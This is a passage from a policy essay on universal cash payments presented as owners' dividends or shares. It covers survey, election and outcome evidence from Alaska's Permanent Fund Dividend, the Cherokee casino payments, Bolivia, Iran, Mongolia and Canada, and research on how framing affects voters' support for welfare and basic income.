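Interviewers also read out reasons for protecting the dividend from cuts, including ownership, and asked how persuasive each was on a scale from 0 to 10.

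| "The best thing about the PFD is…" | Rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|
| It helps struggling families | 74% |
| It treats all Alaskans equally | 70% |
| It is the fairest way to distribute the fund's earnings | 65% |
| It helps the poor and needy the most | 60% |
| It reimburses Alaskans for "oil that's rightfully ours" | 59% |
| Every Alaskan gets it | 57% |
| The money basically comes from the oil companies | 39% |

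Alaskans accept that they are owners, but they find help for families a more persuasive argument for the dividend. Rightful ownership is no more persuasive than helping the poor. Of the arguments listed, the source of the money persuaded the fewest people. When interviewers asked roughly 200 respondents for their own best reason for protecting the dividend, 11% said that it belongs to the people and 12% said that it helps the poor. The dividend's legitimacy seems to rest on several explanations at once. Paying everyone makes this easier, because supporters can praise how it helps people without singling anyone out as needy.

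About 3% of voters said the Permanent Fund was free money or something people had not earned. They made up about one in eight of the 22% who did not feel positive about the fund. Harstad did not ask voters who liked the fund for their objections, so the true figure may be higher.

Alaskans may still believe that length of residence should count in deciding who is paid, even though the courts stopped the legislature from acting on that belief through its 1980 law. Of those asked, 90% favoured paying every full-time resident, and 72% strongly favoured it. For paying people who had lived in Alaska for a year and a half, support was 71%, with 42% strongly in favour. Slightly more people (74%) were willing to include millionaires.

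### Work, and people on other benefits

The complaint that surfers live off workers would be more serious if the dividend led many people to stop working. Because almost every Alaskan received it, Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that matched Alaska's employment rate and workforce from 1977 to 1981. The average drew on Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

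Employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in its synthetic twin, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. To see how often such a gap would arise by chance, the researchers repeated the comparison 1,836 times for other states and years, as if each had introduced a dividend. The gap was larger than Alaska's in 94% of these trials. But part-time work rose by 1.8 points (0.4 to 3.2) from about 10% of the population, and by 3.5 points among married women.

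Jones and Marinescu think the dividend may lead some people to work less while local spending of it creates jobs for others. A simpler possibility is that about $3,900 a year for an average family is too little to matter much. In the 2017 survey, 1% of employed voters said that $2,000 a year per person would make them work less, but 20% said so for $12,000. The dividend is therefore weak evidence about payments large enough to live on. It cannot test Krebs's or Anderson's view that people need recognition for their contributions, because almost nobody lives on it instead of working.

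A universal payment can be worthless to the poorest people if other programmes count it as income and reduce their benefits. The Alaska Statutes' *Eligibility for public assistance* (2024) bars the Department of Health from counting the dividend when it decides who is poor enough for aid, unless federal law requires it to. Where people would still lose benefits such as food stamps, the state replaces the lost benefits with "hold harmless" payments, according to the Alaska Office of Management and Budget.

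Every dividend recipient pays for this protection, which cost each of them $27.34 in 2001, according to a cost estimate for an Alaska bill that would have ended it for many claimants. Without this protection, the state would give poor residents an owner's share and then take much of it back because they were poor. A payer that calls its money a share needs a similar rule, or benefit claimants will have good reason to doubt that it is one.

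### Do owners defend their share?

Supporters of dividends often argue that people will defend money they own more strongly than welfare. Alaska's legislators hoped for something similar in 1980, since one stated purpose of their law was to involve residents more in managing the fund.

The surveys only partly support this claim. In 1984, 78% agreed that they were owners with a right to an equal share, but 71% said they would rather end the dividend than pay income tax if the state ran short of money. By 2017, agreement with the ownership statement had risen by only six points, but 64% preferred to keep the dividend and pay the tax. Belief in ownership cannot explain such a large change, because most people already held it in 1984.

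Familiarity and dependence are more likely explanations. In 1984 the dividend was two years old and paid $331. In the two decades before 2017 it usually paid more than $1,000, and by 2017 far more people saw it as an important source of income in their community. The two surveys are not fully comparable, though, because the 1984 survey covered all adults and the 2017 survey covered only voters, who had recently seen the governor cut their dividend.

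Votes and lawsuits are stronger evidence than survey answers. In an advisory vote in September 1999, 83% of voters rejected using part of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. In the official pamphlet, held among the Alaska Legislature's papers, opponents asked voters whether the government would really spend $500 of their money more wisely than they could themselves. Opponents also objected that tourists and seasonal workers would pay nothing towards the state's costs. These arguments appeal to distrust of politicians and to fairness as well as to ownership.

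After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. Senator Mike Dunleavy proposed bills to pay the rest, but they did not pass. In the memo *Supplemental dividend appropriation bills*, a legislative lawyer advised him on how the bills would work (Martin, 2017).

Another senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former senators sued to restore the money. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the formula does not commit any money by itself. The legislature has to approve the dividend each year, like other spending, and the governor can veto it, so Alaskans have no enforceable right to a particular sum. Weeks earlier, BIEN's *US survey shows majority support for Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017) had reported the survey results and a new dividend of about $1,100.

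Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends, but the legislature has generally paid less than the formula gives. Since 2018 it has also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund had grown to $91.9 billion, and its latest transfer made up about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. A $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people costs $600 million, less than a sixth of the $3.8 billion transfer.

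The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed writing it into the constitution to take the decision about its size away from the legislature (Alaska Legislature, 2026). The proposal would cap the yearly withdrawal from the fund at 5% and put half of the withdrawal toward dividends (City of Unalaska, *State Legislative Report*, 2026). At the fund's present value, each person would receive up to about $3,800, and public services would get about $1.7 billion a year less than they do with a $1,000 dividend.

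In early April the House budget bill still included a full dividend, according to the City of Unalaska. Later that month the House voted 21 to 19 to pass a version with $1,500, and the Senate Finance Committee cut this to $1,000 plus an energy payment.

Alaskans have kept the dividend going for more than forty years, but since 2016 they have not protected its size. Many have interests on both sides of the dispute over how large it should be, because they own the fund and also use the schools and roads that it pays for. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts poorer families most, and compares the dividend to the investment income that richer families already have. The middle fifth of American households received about $1,300 from interest, dividends and rent in 2024, so the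 $4,800 that a family of four received in Alaska in 2026 is a large addition.

Owning something does not necessarily bring a right to a fixed income from it. Shareholders in an ordinary company also depend on its directors to declare a dividend, but they can sell their shares, whereas Alaskans lose theirs when they move away. Alaskans do have a formula from which they can work out roughly what they should have received. In the Kampala games, people demanded more when they heard that a stated sum was theirs, and the formula may have a similar effect. Politicians still call the amount it produces a "full" dividend, which makes the shortfall in the actual payment easy to see.

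### Dignity without a comparison group

Nearly 600,000 of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people qualified for the 2026 payment, and they had to apply for it. In Besley and Coate's terms, applying reveals little about a person when nearly everybody does it. A payer may therefore be able to require an application without creating much stigma, if the payment is universal and the form has no questions about need.

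That is an inference from behaviour, because Harstad did not ask anyone whether they felt ashamed, respected or indebted. In the closest results, 81% thought dividends helped their quality of life and 56% thought they helped their sense of security. But people may say the same of any extra income.

Even with better questions, Alaska alone could not show that the description of the payment matters, because the state has never paid one group of residents a "dividend" and another group the same sum as "assistance". Alaskans may be comfortable with the money because they think they own it, because everyone gets it, because it is modest, because no income tax visibly pays for it, or because they grew up with it. The 2017 answers could also be a result of the dividend instead of an explanation for it, since people who have heard for 35 years that they are owners are likely to agree when an interviewer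 says so.

Many Alaskans receive both the dividend and need-based aid, and researchers could ask them about each, as they did with Boston parents who had received both a tax refund and welfare. In 2026 the state also paid each dividend recipient $1,000 as a dividend and $200 as energy relief, with no test of need for either. A survey could ask whether recipients think of the energy relief as theirs in the same way as the dividend.

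The Alaska Legislature's *House Bill No. 327* (2026), which Representative Schwanke introduced in February, would replace "permanent fund dividend" with "resource dividend" throughout state law. If it passes, researchers could survey people before and after the change to see whether a name that refers to oil and minerals makes them feel more like owners than one that refers to an investment fund. The bill also deals with the fund that pays the dividends, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the name from that of any financial change.

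## Other dividends and revenue-sharing payments

Other governments have already done the kind of renaming that Alaska's legislature considered in 2026. Bolivia renamed a pension after dignity, Canada renamed a carbon tax rebate, and one Native American tribe lets its members take casino money under either of two names. Iran has paid cash to almost everyone out of savings on fuel subsidies, and Mongolia has done so out of mining revenue.

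### Casino money for every Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in western North Carolina, opened a casino in 1996. Half of the profits pay for tribal services, and the tribe divides the other half equally among its members twice a year. An infant's share is the same as an elder's, according to Jumper (2016), the editor of the tribe's newspaper. The tribe keeps children's money in trust until they are 18 and have finished high school, or until 21 if they have not. It also required them to take a money management course, after some 18-year-olds had wasted their payments in earlier years.

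Each member received just over $7,000 in 2010 and $12,559 before tax in 2018, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Casino profits set records* (2018). The payments rise and fall with the casino's profits. One December payment fell 14%, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Per cap numbers indicate faltering casino revenues* (2023), which described members as receiving the money "as shareholders in the tribe's casino enterprise". Some members expect more security than a shareholder gets. After an earlier fall of about 12%, Charlene Cornwell complained that the tribe had promised the cheques would never go down. Others refuse the money because they object to gambling on religious grounds, so people can reject money that belongs to them if they dislike its source.

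The best evidence on recipients comes from a study of children's mental health that happened to start three years before the casino opened. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Simeonova and colleagues, 2015) uses that study's data on 1,420 children, about a quarter of them American Indian, who were 9, 11 or 13 at the start. The payments were then about $4,000 a year for each adult. The younger Cherokee children spent more of their childhood in families that received the money, so the paper could compare them with the oldest group and with non-Indian children nearby.

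By 16, children in families that received the payments had fewer symptoms of emotional and behavioural disorders, and those who had been doing worst gained most. A review, *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, gives the reductions as 0.37 and 0.23 standard deviations. Parents worked as much as before, their mental health improved, and they got on better with each other and their children.

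The gains lasted into adulthood. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, followed 1,266 of the children to age 25 or 30. Those whose families had received the money reported a third as many symptoms of anxiety as the others and half as many of depression, after adjusting for differences that predated the casino. They did not score better on a scale of social relationships, the outcome closest to a person's standing with others.

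The payments were not randomly assigned, and only American Indian families received them. The tribe also spent casino money on health care, education and housing, which could account for some of the gains. Copeland and colleagues think the payments themselves mattered, because people did better the longer their families had received them and the more Cherokee parents they had at home. But having two parents at home may help children even without the payments.

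None of these studies examined whether recipients felt respected, or whether it mattered that the money was a share. In Smoky Mountain News' *A rising tide lifts all boats*, Freeman Owle, a tribal member who taught in Cherokee schools for 13 years, said the biggest difference he had seen was in people's "self concept". He recalled that people kept their heads down when he was a child. His pupils also had new schools and a tribe with growing economic power, so he could not have known how much of the change was due to the cheques.

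Other Native Americans see such payments differently. Galanda (2014), in *Tribal Per Capitas and Self-Termination*, quotes Lance Morgan, who runs the Ho-Chunk tribe's company, calling them a "new form of welfare" that prolongs dependency. Recipients can therefore jointly own a business and still face the same criticism as welfare claimants.

The tribe has since let adult members choose how their payment is labeled. According to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *GenWell Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), they can give up their "per capita" payment and receive a "general welfare" benefit instead, which the tribe expects to be the same amount. Federal law taxes only the per capita payment, so a member who pays 12% federal tax would gain $1,200 by switching a $10,000 payment. Members who switch do not have to show need or keep receipts, because the tribe has determined that members'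 average living costs exceed the payment.

An owner's share thus becomes need-based aid on paper, while its source, amount and recipients stay the same. The tribe expected some members to be uncomfortable with the programme at first and made it voluntary. If it published how many members chose to pay the tax, researchers could see whether anyone gave up money to avoid the word "welfare", although some may just not have filled in the form. An audit by Blankenship (2026) shows that the tribe issued both kinds of payment on June 1, 2026.

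In 2026, the tribe also approved a yearly payment from its cannabis business. In an interview for *Growing and growing* (McKie B.P., 2026), the manager called it "a testament to the power of our sovereignty". The payment combines an owner's share with something closer to an earned return, because the tribe set up and runs the cannabis company, whereas nobody made the oil that Alaskans own.

### A pension named for dignity

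Bolivia's *Renta Dignidad*, or Dignity Pension, began in 1996 as the Bonosol, which used the proceeds from privatising the country's utilities to pay everyone over 65 a yearly pension of 1,800 bolivianos, then about $220. According to Global Action on Aging's *Renta Dignidad*, the privatisation fund was running out when President Evo Morales replaced the scheme in November 2007. The new pension started at 60 and drew on a tax on oil and gas. It paid 2,400 bolivianos a year to people without another pension and 1,800 to those with one.

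Müller, who studied the politics of the scheme, describes how the left first challenged the Bonosol and then took it over. Morales's government changed the name, the source, the age limit and the amount together, so nobody can tell how much the word "dignity" contributed to the pension's reception. The name also appears in the constitution that voters approved in 2009, which gives every older person the right to a dignified old age.

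HelpAge International's *Redistribution of wealth and old age social protection in Bolivia* credits the scheme with giving the poorest country in South America one of the region's highest rates of pension coverage. Most Latin American governments restricted such pensions to the poor, but collecting this one reveals only that a Bolivian is over 60. This should spare recipients the shameful revelation that Wolff worried about, though that is an inference from the rules, not a measured result.

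Recipients have a claim as older people rather than as owners of the gas. The amount they receive does not follow gas revenue, which protects them when revenue falls but requires the government to find the money elsewhere. Saravia (2024), an economist who wants to abolish Bolivia's cash payments, wrote that the gas tax brought in $2,241 million in 2014 and would bring in $812 million in 2024. The pension's 30% share would have fallen from about $670 million to $240 million. In 2022 the government tried to fill the gap with the profits of the public pension manager. By then the pension's name and funding source had changed and the government that created it was gone, which suggests that older Bolivians' claim to it does not depend on gas.

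### Iran's compensation for dearer fuel

In December 2010 Iran raised energy and bread prices to two to nine times their previous level. In return it paid households about $45 per person a month (Salehi-Isfahani, 2014), which came to 29% of the median household's income. The payment was compensation for the higher prices, but Iranians called it *yaraneh*, which means subsidy.

Iran's government expected people to doubt that they would ever receive the money. According to Brookings' *Iran Subsidy Reform amid Regional Turmoil*, it opened bank accounts for heads of household, usually men, and deposited about $90 per person, which they could see but not withdraw. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad then announced on television at ten in the evening that prices would rise at midnight and that people could withdraw the money the same day. Salehi-Isfahani thinks the compensation was essential to the reform's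 early success, because much smaller increases in fuel prices have caused unrest elsewhere. GiveDirectly might have met less disbelief in Homa Bay if people there could have seen the money before deciding whether to accept it.

According to the Economic Research Forum, Iran's government meant to pay only poorer families but paid all of them because it could not identify the poorer ones. Newspapers later claimed that the poor were giving up work. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei had found no evidence of this, and that some people had started working longer hours.

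By 2013 Iran's new government wanted to give cash payments to fewer people. Trend's *Iran's first vice president calls on people to withdraw from receiving cash* reports that the president's chief of staff ruled out cutting off rich families because identifying them would breach their privacy. Poor people who apply for means-tested benefits rarely have their privacy protected in this way. Rather than cut off rich families, the government asked everyone who wanted to keep the money to register, and appealed to people who did not need it not to.

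The Iranian government expected 30 million people not to register for subsidies. *Only 3 percent of Iranians give up receiving subsidies* (Niayesh, 2014) reports that only 2.4 million gave up the money, while about 73 million registered. The government put the saving at $470 million. If that covered a year, each of the 2.4 million gave up about $16 a month at the official exchange rate, and the payment would have already lost more than half its value in dollars.

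Few people gave up the payment, even though it was small. One possible reason is that most had presumably paid the higher prices, and people who have borne a loss are due compensation whether they are rich or poor. They may also have doubted that the government would spend the money well, or wanted it themselves. The economy minister had said that the cash would go only to needy families, yet 97% of people registered. Registering, like applying for Alaska's dividend, also revealed little about whether someone was poor.

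The payments were meant to make the price rises acceptable, but they lasted better than the price rises did. The reform had stalled within three years, although parliament later approved further price increases.

### Mongolia's "Resource Share"

Mongolia linked payments to mining revenue before it paid all adults. In January 2007, a fund that received mining taxes raised a universal child benefit from 36,000 to 136,000 tugriks (about $116) a year, according to the ILO's *Mongolia*.

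The country's two main parties then competed over cash in the 2008 election. The Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks, roughly $700, under the name "The Resource Share". The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments* describes how the rival party first called this unaffordable and then offered 1.5 million. The name clearly presented the money as an owner's share, but the parties set the amount by outbidding each other, as if they were campaigning with gifts.

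The parties paid the money through a new Human Development Fund. *MNT 2.4 trillion to be distributed to citizens by HDF reports Finance* (2011), a news report on the plans for 2012, said that older and disabled people would each get 1 million tugriks in cash. The other 2.2 million citizens could choose between the same amount in cash and mining company shares of equal value. Mongolia's was the only one of the five governments to offer people shares. According to Assa.mn, it later began buying back shares in the Tavan Tolgoi coal mine.

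Mongolia's payments significantly reduced poverty and inequality, according to Devpolicy, a blog on aid and development. But the government based them on election promises rather than mining revenue, and had to borrow when they exceeded that revenue. The IMF and the World Bank blamed the 2011 spending for 14% inflation. Brookings' *Mongolia's Quest to Balance Human Development in its Booming Mineral-Based Economy* reports that 87% of people would have preferred non-cash benefits. In the Alaskan surveys, by contrast, most people preferred direct payments.

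Yeung and Howes (2015, *Resources-to-Cash*) judged Mongolia's scheme a failure that had lost political and public support because it was poorly designed. Their research included interviews with officials, charities and academics, and two focus groups, so it offers more evidence on why the scheme failed than on how individual recipients felt. Mongolia has since barred candidates from promising money or jobs, a law that treats the payments as bribes to voters rather than as property.

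### Canada's unnoticed rebate

In 2019 Canada's federal government introduced a carbon tax in provinces without an adequate one of their own, and returned the proceeds collected from households as a rebate. The amount depended on where a household lived and how many people it had, not on income. The parliamentary budget office estimated that 80% of households would get back more than they paid. The government called the rebate the Climate Action Incentive Payment and gave it to one adult in each household as a credit on their tax return.

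The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues surveyed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In July 2019, just after the first rebates, only 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly believed they had received one. In Alberta and British Columbia, which had no federal rebate, more than a tenth thought they had.

| Province | Average estimate of the rebate | True average |
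|---|---|---|
| Ontario | C$149 | C$217 |
| Saskatchewan | C$268 | C$444 |

Support for carbon pricing changed little over the five surveys. It stayed within two points of its starting level in Ontario and rose by five points to 32% in Saskatchewan. Party loyalty mattered much more. In Saskatchewan in May 2020, 81% of Liberal supporters backed carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservatives.

Ignorance of the rebate does not seem to have been the only problem. In an experiment with 605 people in the two provinces, half saw a mock-up of their own tax return showing the correct rebate. This raised their estimates of the rebate but not their support for the tax. It also made them less likely to believe that the rebate covered what the tax cost them, mainly among Conservatives. The sum may have looked small next to the costs they imagined, or seeing it may have reminded them of a tax they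 disliked.

Since 2008, Switzerland has returned part of its carbon tax revenue to residents as a discount on their health insurance bills. Mildenberger and colleagues found that 85% of Swiss residents did not know they received it. Telling people about the discount raised support for the existing tax by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for a higher one. Informing people about a payment can therefore win some support where a tax is less contested. Both countries had made the payment easy to miss.

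Canada later made the payment quarterly and sent it to bank accounts or by cheque. In 2024 it renamed the payment the Canada Carbon Rebate. The new name explained where the money came from, but it also tied the payment more closely to an unpopular tax. The government doubled the supplement for rural residents that year, so a change in opinion could have come from either the name or the larger supplement. The Government of Canada says it paid the supplement to some people by mistake and began notifying them in April 2025 that it would recover the money.

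By then the scheme was ending, even though most households had been getting more than they paid. Mark Carney scrapped the consumer carbon tax as one of his first acts as prime minister, calling it "too divisive when we should be pulling together" (Daily Hive, 2025). The final rebates started going out on April 22, 2025 (CTV News, *Final carbon tax rebate payments being sent out starting today*, 2025).

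### Why only one became a share

| Scheme | Payer's description | Did the amount follow the revenue? | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee casino payments | Members' share of profits, or a "general welfare" benefit | Yes | Each adult, with children's money in trust |
| Bolivia's Dignity Pension | A pension for every older person | No | Each person over 60 |
| Iran's cash payments | Compensation for higher prices | No | The head of each household |
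| Mongolia's payments | A share of mining wealth | No, it followed election promises | Each citizen |
| Canada's carbon rebate | A climate incentive, later a rebate | Yes | One adult in each household |

The Cherokee payments are the only ones that people have clearly treated as a share, though some members expected a guaranteed income. The tribe existed long before the casino, so members already knew they belonged to a group that could own one. They can see the business, and their cheques reflect how well it is doing. Mongolia used the language of ownership but gave people no rule for working out what they were due, and the payments looked like election gifts. Alaska's formula provides such a rule, though the state no longer follows it.

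Bolivia's universal pension is an ordinary benefit funded partly by gas revenue, and receiving it in this form seems to do Bolivians no harm. It has lasted the longest of the four national schemes, and its place in the budget is based on a constitutional right. A universal pension may therefore be good enough for governments that care more about sparing recipients stigma than about making them feel like owners.

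Canada's rebate was tied to revenue as closely as the Cherokee payments are, but many people never noticed it. An unnoticed payment spares recipients embarrassment but cannot make them feel respected or win their support. Iranians, by contrast, had seen the money sitting in their accounts and knew exactly what they would lose.

These comparisons suggest explanations but cannot test them, because five schemes are too few to separate the effects of the many ways in which they differ. The evidence also covers different things in each place: mental health among the Cherokee, awareness in Canada, public opinion in Mongolia and decisions to register in Iran. Bolivia has the least evidence about dignity, although its payment's name refers to dignity most directly. A scheme's survival is a poor substitute for such evidence, since a government can end a popular payment when money runs short or keep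 an unpopular one because it fears the reaction.

Mongolia's experience disproves the claim that calling money a share makes the public defend it, and Canada's disproves the claim that people support any policy that leaves them better off. But two cases are not enough to show that such payments usually fail. Yeung and Howes make the same point about their own case, warning readers not to dismiss cash payments from mining because one country designed them badly.

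## How framing changes voters' support

Canada and Mongolia both paid money to most of their people, and neither scheme kept the public's support. Voters' opinions affect recipients because voters help decide how large a payment is and what people must do to get it, and because any contempt voters feel for recipients is part of the stigma. In the American survey by Lasky-Fink and colleagues, people with a lower opinion of recipients were also more willing to accept work and paperwork requirements.

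### The word "welfare"

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. Since 1984 it has randomly varied the wording. In 1985, 64.7% of people asked about "assistance to the poor" said the country spent too little on it, but only 19.3% of those asked about "welfare" did. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) compared this result with polls by other organisations going back to 1968. On average, support was 39 percentage points higher for helping the poor than for welfare.

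The gap in support between "assistance to the poor" and "welfare" has been stable. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith 2006) reports that it averaged 43.7 points over 15 surveys and stayed between 38 and 47. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son 2019) reports that in 2018, people who wanted more assistance to the poor outnumbered those who wanted less by 66 points, while people who wanted less welfare outnumbered those who wanted more by 15. Net support for both was about 15 points higher than in 2014, so Americans had become more generous, but the gap between the two phrases had not closed.

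Race may help explain who opposes spending, but not why spending on "welfare" is so much less popular than spending on "the poor". A common explanation for the gap is that white Americans hear "welfare" as a code word for Black recipients, but Smith found that opponents of both kinds of spending held less tolerant racial attitudes, to about the same degree. Smith thought "welfare" also made people think of waste and bureaucracy. The evidence for this is indirect, because the survey did not ask about waste. People who wanted less welfare spending tended to think their own taxes were too high, whereas people who wanted less spending on the poor were slightly less likely than others to think so.

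Question wording sways people who have attended college as well as those who haven't, though somewhat less. Researchers used to assume that it mainly swayed people with little education or weak opinions. Rasinski tested this in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, using the surveys from 1984 to 1986. In 1986 the gap was 47 points among people whose education ended with high school and 34 points among those who had attended college. Rasinski concluded that the two phrases bring different things to mind, so people are in effect answering different questions.

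One of the questions seems to be about people and the other about a programme. In the polls that Smith collected, spending on "the unemployed" was more popular than welfare by 12 points on average, but food stamps, a programme, did no better than welfare. A more recent experiment is consistent with this. In June 2024 YouGov asked 1,105 Americans about government benefits, calling them "welfare" for half the sample and "assistance" for the other half, and found no significant difference. With about 550 people in each half, the poll would probably have detected a gap of seven points or more, and certainly one of 40.

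YouGov changed only the label in its questions about spending. Both versions named the groups who got the money, and 56% of respondents said poor people received too little. The General Social Survey drops "welfare" and mentions the poor at the same time, and the mention of the poor may explain much of the difference in support.

YouGov's respondents also held low opinions of the system under either name. About half (52%) thought most recipients stayed on benefits long-term, and 36% thought at least half of recipients were claiming fraudulently. Voters might therefore keep the same doubts about a benefit renamed a "dividend" unless the new name also changed whom they pictured receiving it.

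### Two attempts to persuade conservatives

Voters picture a basic income differently because everyone receives it, but most American conservatives still oppose the idea. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 84% of conservatives opposed a basic income and 72% of liberals favoured it. Andrew Yang campaigned for the Democratic presidential nomination that year. According to the Jain Family Institute (2022), an American research group, he brought the policy wide attention by proposing $1,000 a month for everyone under the name "freedom dividend".

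Catherine Thomas, who had led the Nairobi experiment, and other psychologists ran three online experiments with 1,888 American adults to test whether an appeal to freedom could win conservatives' support for a payment to everyone (Thomas, Walton and colleagues, 2022, *Mitigating welfare-related prejudice and partisanship among U.S. conservatives with moral reframing*). Explaining the policy's features, such as the lack of conditions, did not win support from both political sides or overcome negative stereotypes of recipients. This casts some doubt on the idea that paying everyone removes stigma by itself, because people who only read about such a payment still thought badly of those who would get it.

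Conservatives were more favourable to basic income when it was described as a way to advance financial freedom, by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.46). They also stereotyped recipients less, by 0.27 standard deviations (0.16 to 0.38), and felt closer to them.

The political scientist Eddy Yeung (2022) found in *Can Conservatives Be Persuaded?* that appeals to two other conservative values did not increase conservatives' support for a basic income. In September 2021, Yeung gave 2,530 American adults the same short description of the policy. One group read only the description. A second group also read that the policy would create "a level playing field" and make people more self-reliant. A third also read that it would limit government and cut bureaucracy. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly in favour). Yeung classed 632 people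 as conservative because they gave conservative answers to at least five of ten policy questions.

| | Freedom message | Level playing field | Limited government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Thomas and colleagues | Yeung | Yeung |
| Change in conservatives' support, in standard deviations | +0.36 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Statistically significant | Yes | No | No |
| Change in stereotypes of recipients | −0.27 | Not measured | Not measured |

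Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Conservatives' average support was 1.28 with no message, 1.36 with the first message and 1.39 with the second. Given the margins of error, the true effect could be as large as about 0.4 points, but an effect as large as the freedom message's would be about 0.6 points on Yeung's scale. The definition of a conservative doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because Yeung got the same result for people who called themselves conservative.

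Differences between the samples don't easily explain the results either. Both teams recruited American adults online. *Narratives of freedom reduce conservative opposition to a universal basic income policy*, an earlier version of the freedom study, reports that Thomas and colleagues used convenience samples, so their participants may have been unusually open to persuasion. But Yeung's participants also came from a commercial online panel, and those who had paid the closest attention were no easier to persuade.

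The content of the messages is a more promising explanation. Both of Yeung's messages drew attention back to the poor, the first with the words "poor households will also be financially empowered" and the second with a reference to existing programmes for the poor. Both also made predictions that a sceptic could doubt, since many conservatives believe free money makes people less self-reliant. A message about financial freedom can instead describe gains for the reader as well as for a poor stranger. In the earlier version of their study, Thomas and colleagues reported exploratory evidence that the freedom message worked because it matched people's values and brought those values to mind.

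Yeung's basic description may also have raised objections that two more sentences could not overcome. It told every group that taxes would pay for the policy and that people would get the money whether or not they worked. When asked to explain their ratings, nearly half of the conservatives wrote about discouraging work, whichever version they had read, and taxes were another common complaint. They ignored the messages about opportunity and bureaucracy. Testing the freedom message after Yeung's description, including the sentence about taxes, would show whether the message can overcome these objections.

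Yeung suspects that party loyalty also played a part. Three-quarters of the conservatives thought Democratic politicians were more likely than Republicans to support a basic income, though the text mentioned no party. Yang was probably not the reason. In a pilot survey, only 23 of 47 conservatives had heard of the policy, and none connected it with him. But party loyalty cannot explain the whole clash, because the conservatives who read about freedom presumably had the same loyalties.

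Even a message that softens conservatives' opposition to a scheme might leave most of them opposed. If the freedom message had worked as well on the conservatives in Yeung's study as it did on the other participants, their average support would have risen from 1.28 to about 1.9, still well below the neutral point of 3.

### Where parties have not taken sides

Taiwan's parties have not yet fought over basic income, so researchers can study framing there without strong party loyalties. *Cultural theory and policy framing in attitudes toward universal basic income* (Yen and Liu, 2026) describes an online experiment in Taiwan in which people read different arguments for the policy. The same argument raised support among people with some cultural worldviews but had little effect on other people, or even lowered their support. These worldviews are fairly stable beliefs about authority and about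 what individuals and groups owe each other.

This fits the freedom result, since an argument worked when it suited the reader's values. It also means that an average can mislead. If a message raises support by five points in one half of the public and lowers it by five in the other, a researcher who looks only at the total will conclude that wording does not matter.

In real campaigns, voters also hear from opponents. In *Work disincentive perceptions and welfare state attitudes*, Lim and Tanaka (2019) asked 1,221 South Koreans about a proposed income payment, either for everyone or only for the poor. Some also read that the payment would discourage work. When the payment was for everyone, this warning substantially reduced support among people with lower incomes but had no detectable effect on people with higher incomes. When the payment was for the poor, the warning reduced support only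 among people with higher incomes.

The warning thus put off the people who would gain most from a universal payment. Lim and Tanaka had expected people on low incomes to react this way if they cared about reducing inequality, because a payment to everyone does less for the poor than the same money spent only on them, and lost work makes it costlier still. But concern about inequality does not explain why richer people stopped supporting a payment only for the poor, which looks more like self-interest. Neither the freedom study nor Yeung's tested how well a favourable message works when voters also hear the case against it.

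### Liking a basic income and choosing one

Favourable survey answers about basic income may also overstate its chances, because people asked about one policy don't have to give up another. In *Who's in for no strings*, Rincón García (2024) ran a conjoint experiment in Spain in March 2019. Respondents saw four pairs of invented cash payments, picked one from each pair and rated both. The payments differed in six ways, including who could receive them, what recipients had to do and how the government would fund them.

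Left-wing respondents rated universal payments higher than centrist and right-wing respondents did, but they rated means-tested payments higher still. People on low incomes also preferred means-tested payments. Employed people favoured selecting recipients by need, while unemployed people had no clear preference. These results match van Oorschot's need criterion. Many people who support a basic income apparently want the state to do more for those in need, and would prefer it to do so directly.

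The evidence that voters dislike unconditional payments is weaker. Neither left-wing nor low-income respondents significantly preferred conditional payments. When Rincón García compared whole packages instead of single features, a universal, unconditional payment was often about as popular as a conditional payment for the poor. Spanish respondents seem to have objected more to paying people who did not need the money than to paying people who did not work, whereas the conservatives in Yeung's study worried mainly about work.

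Two things limit how far the result generalizes. Rincón García excluded about a quarter of the 1,000 respondents for rushing or giving inconsistent answers. Spain also had no national minimum income until 2020, so people may have thought helping the poor was more urgent.

Spanish voters' preference for the means test conflicts with protecting recipients' dignity, because in the American surveys means-tested programmes carried far more stigma than Social Security. One possible compromise is to move the test to the tax system. The Jain Family Institute distinguishes targeting at the "front end", where people must qualify, from targeting at the "back end", where everyone receives the money and people with higher incomes repay some or all of it in tax. Back-end targeting directs the money to those who need it without asking them to prove their need to an official, but voters may not notice the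 targeting unless somebody explains it.

### Naming who pays

Rincón García's results suggest that voters take some account of where the money comes from. Among left-wing respondents, the preference for a means test was no longer significant when the government paid for the scheme by raising taxes on top incomes or on capital. They may object less to giving rich people money when rich people are funding the scheme. Among right-wing respondents, a universal payment did better than a means-tested one when the government funded it by cutting universal welfare spending.

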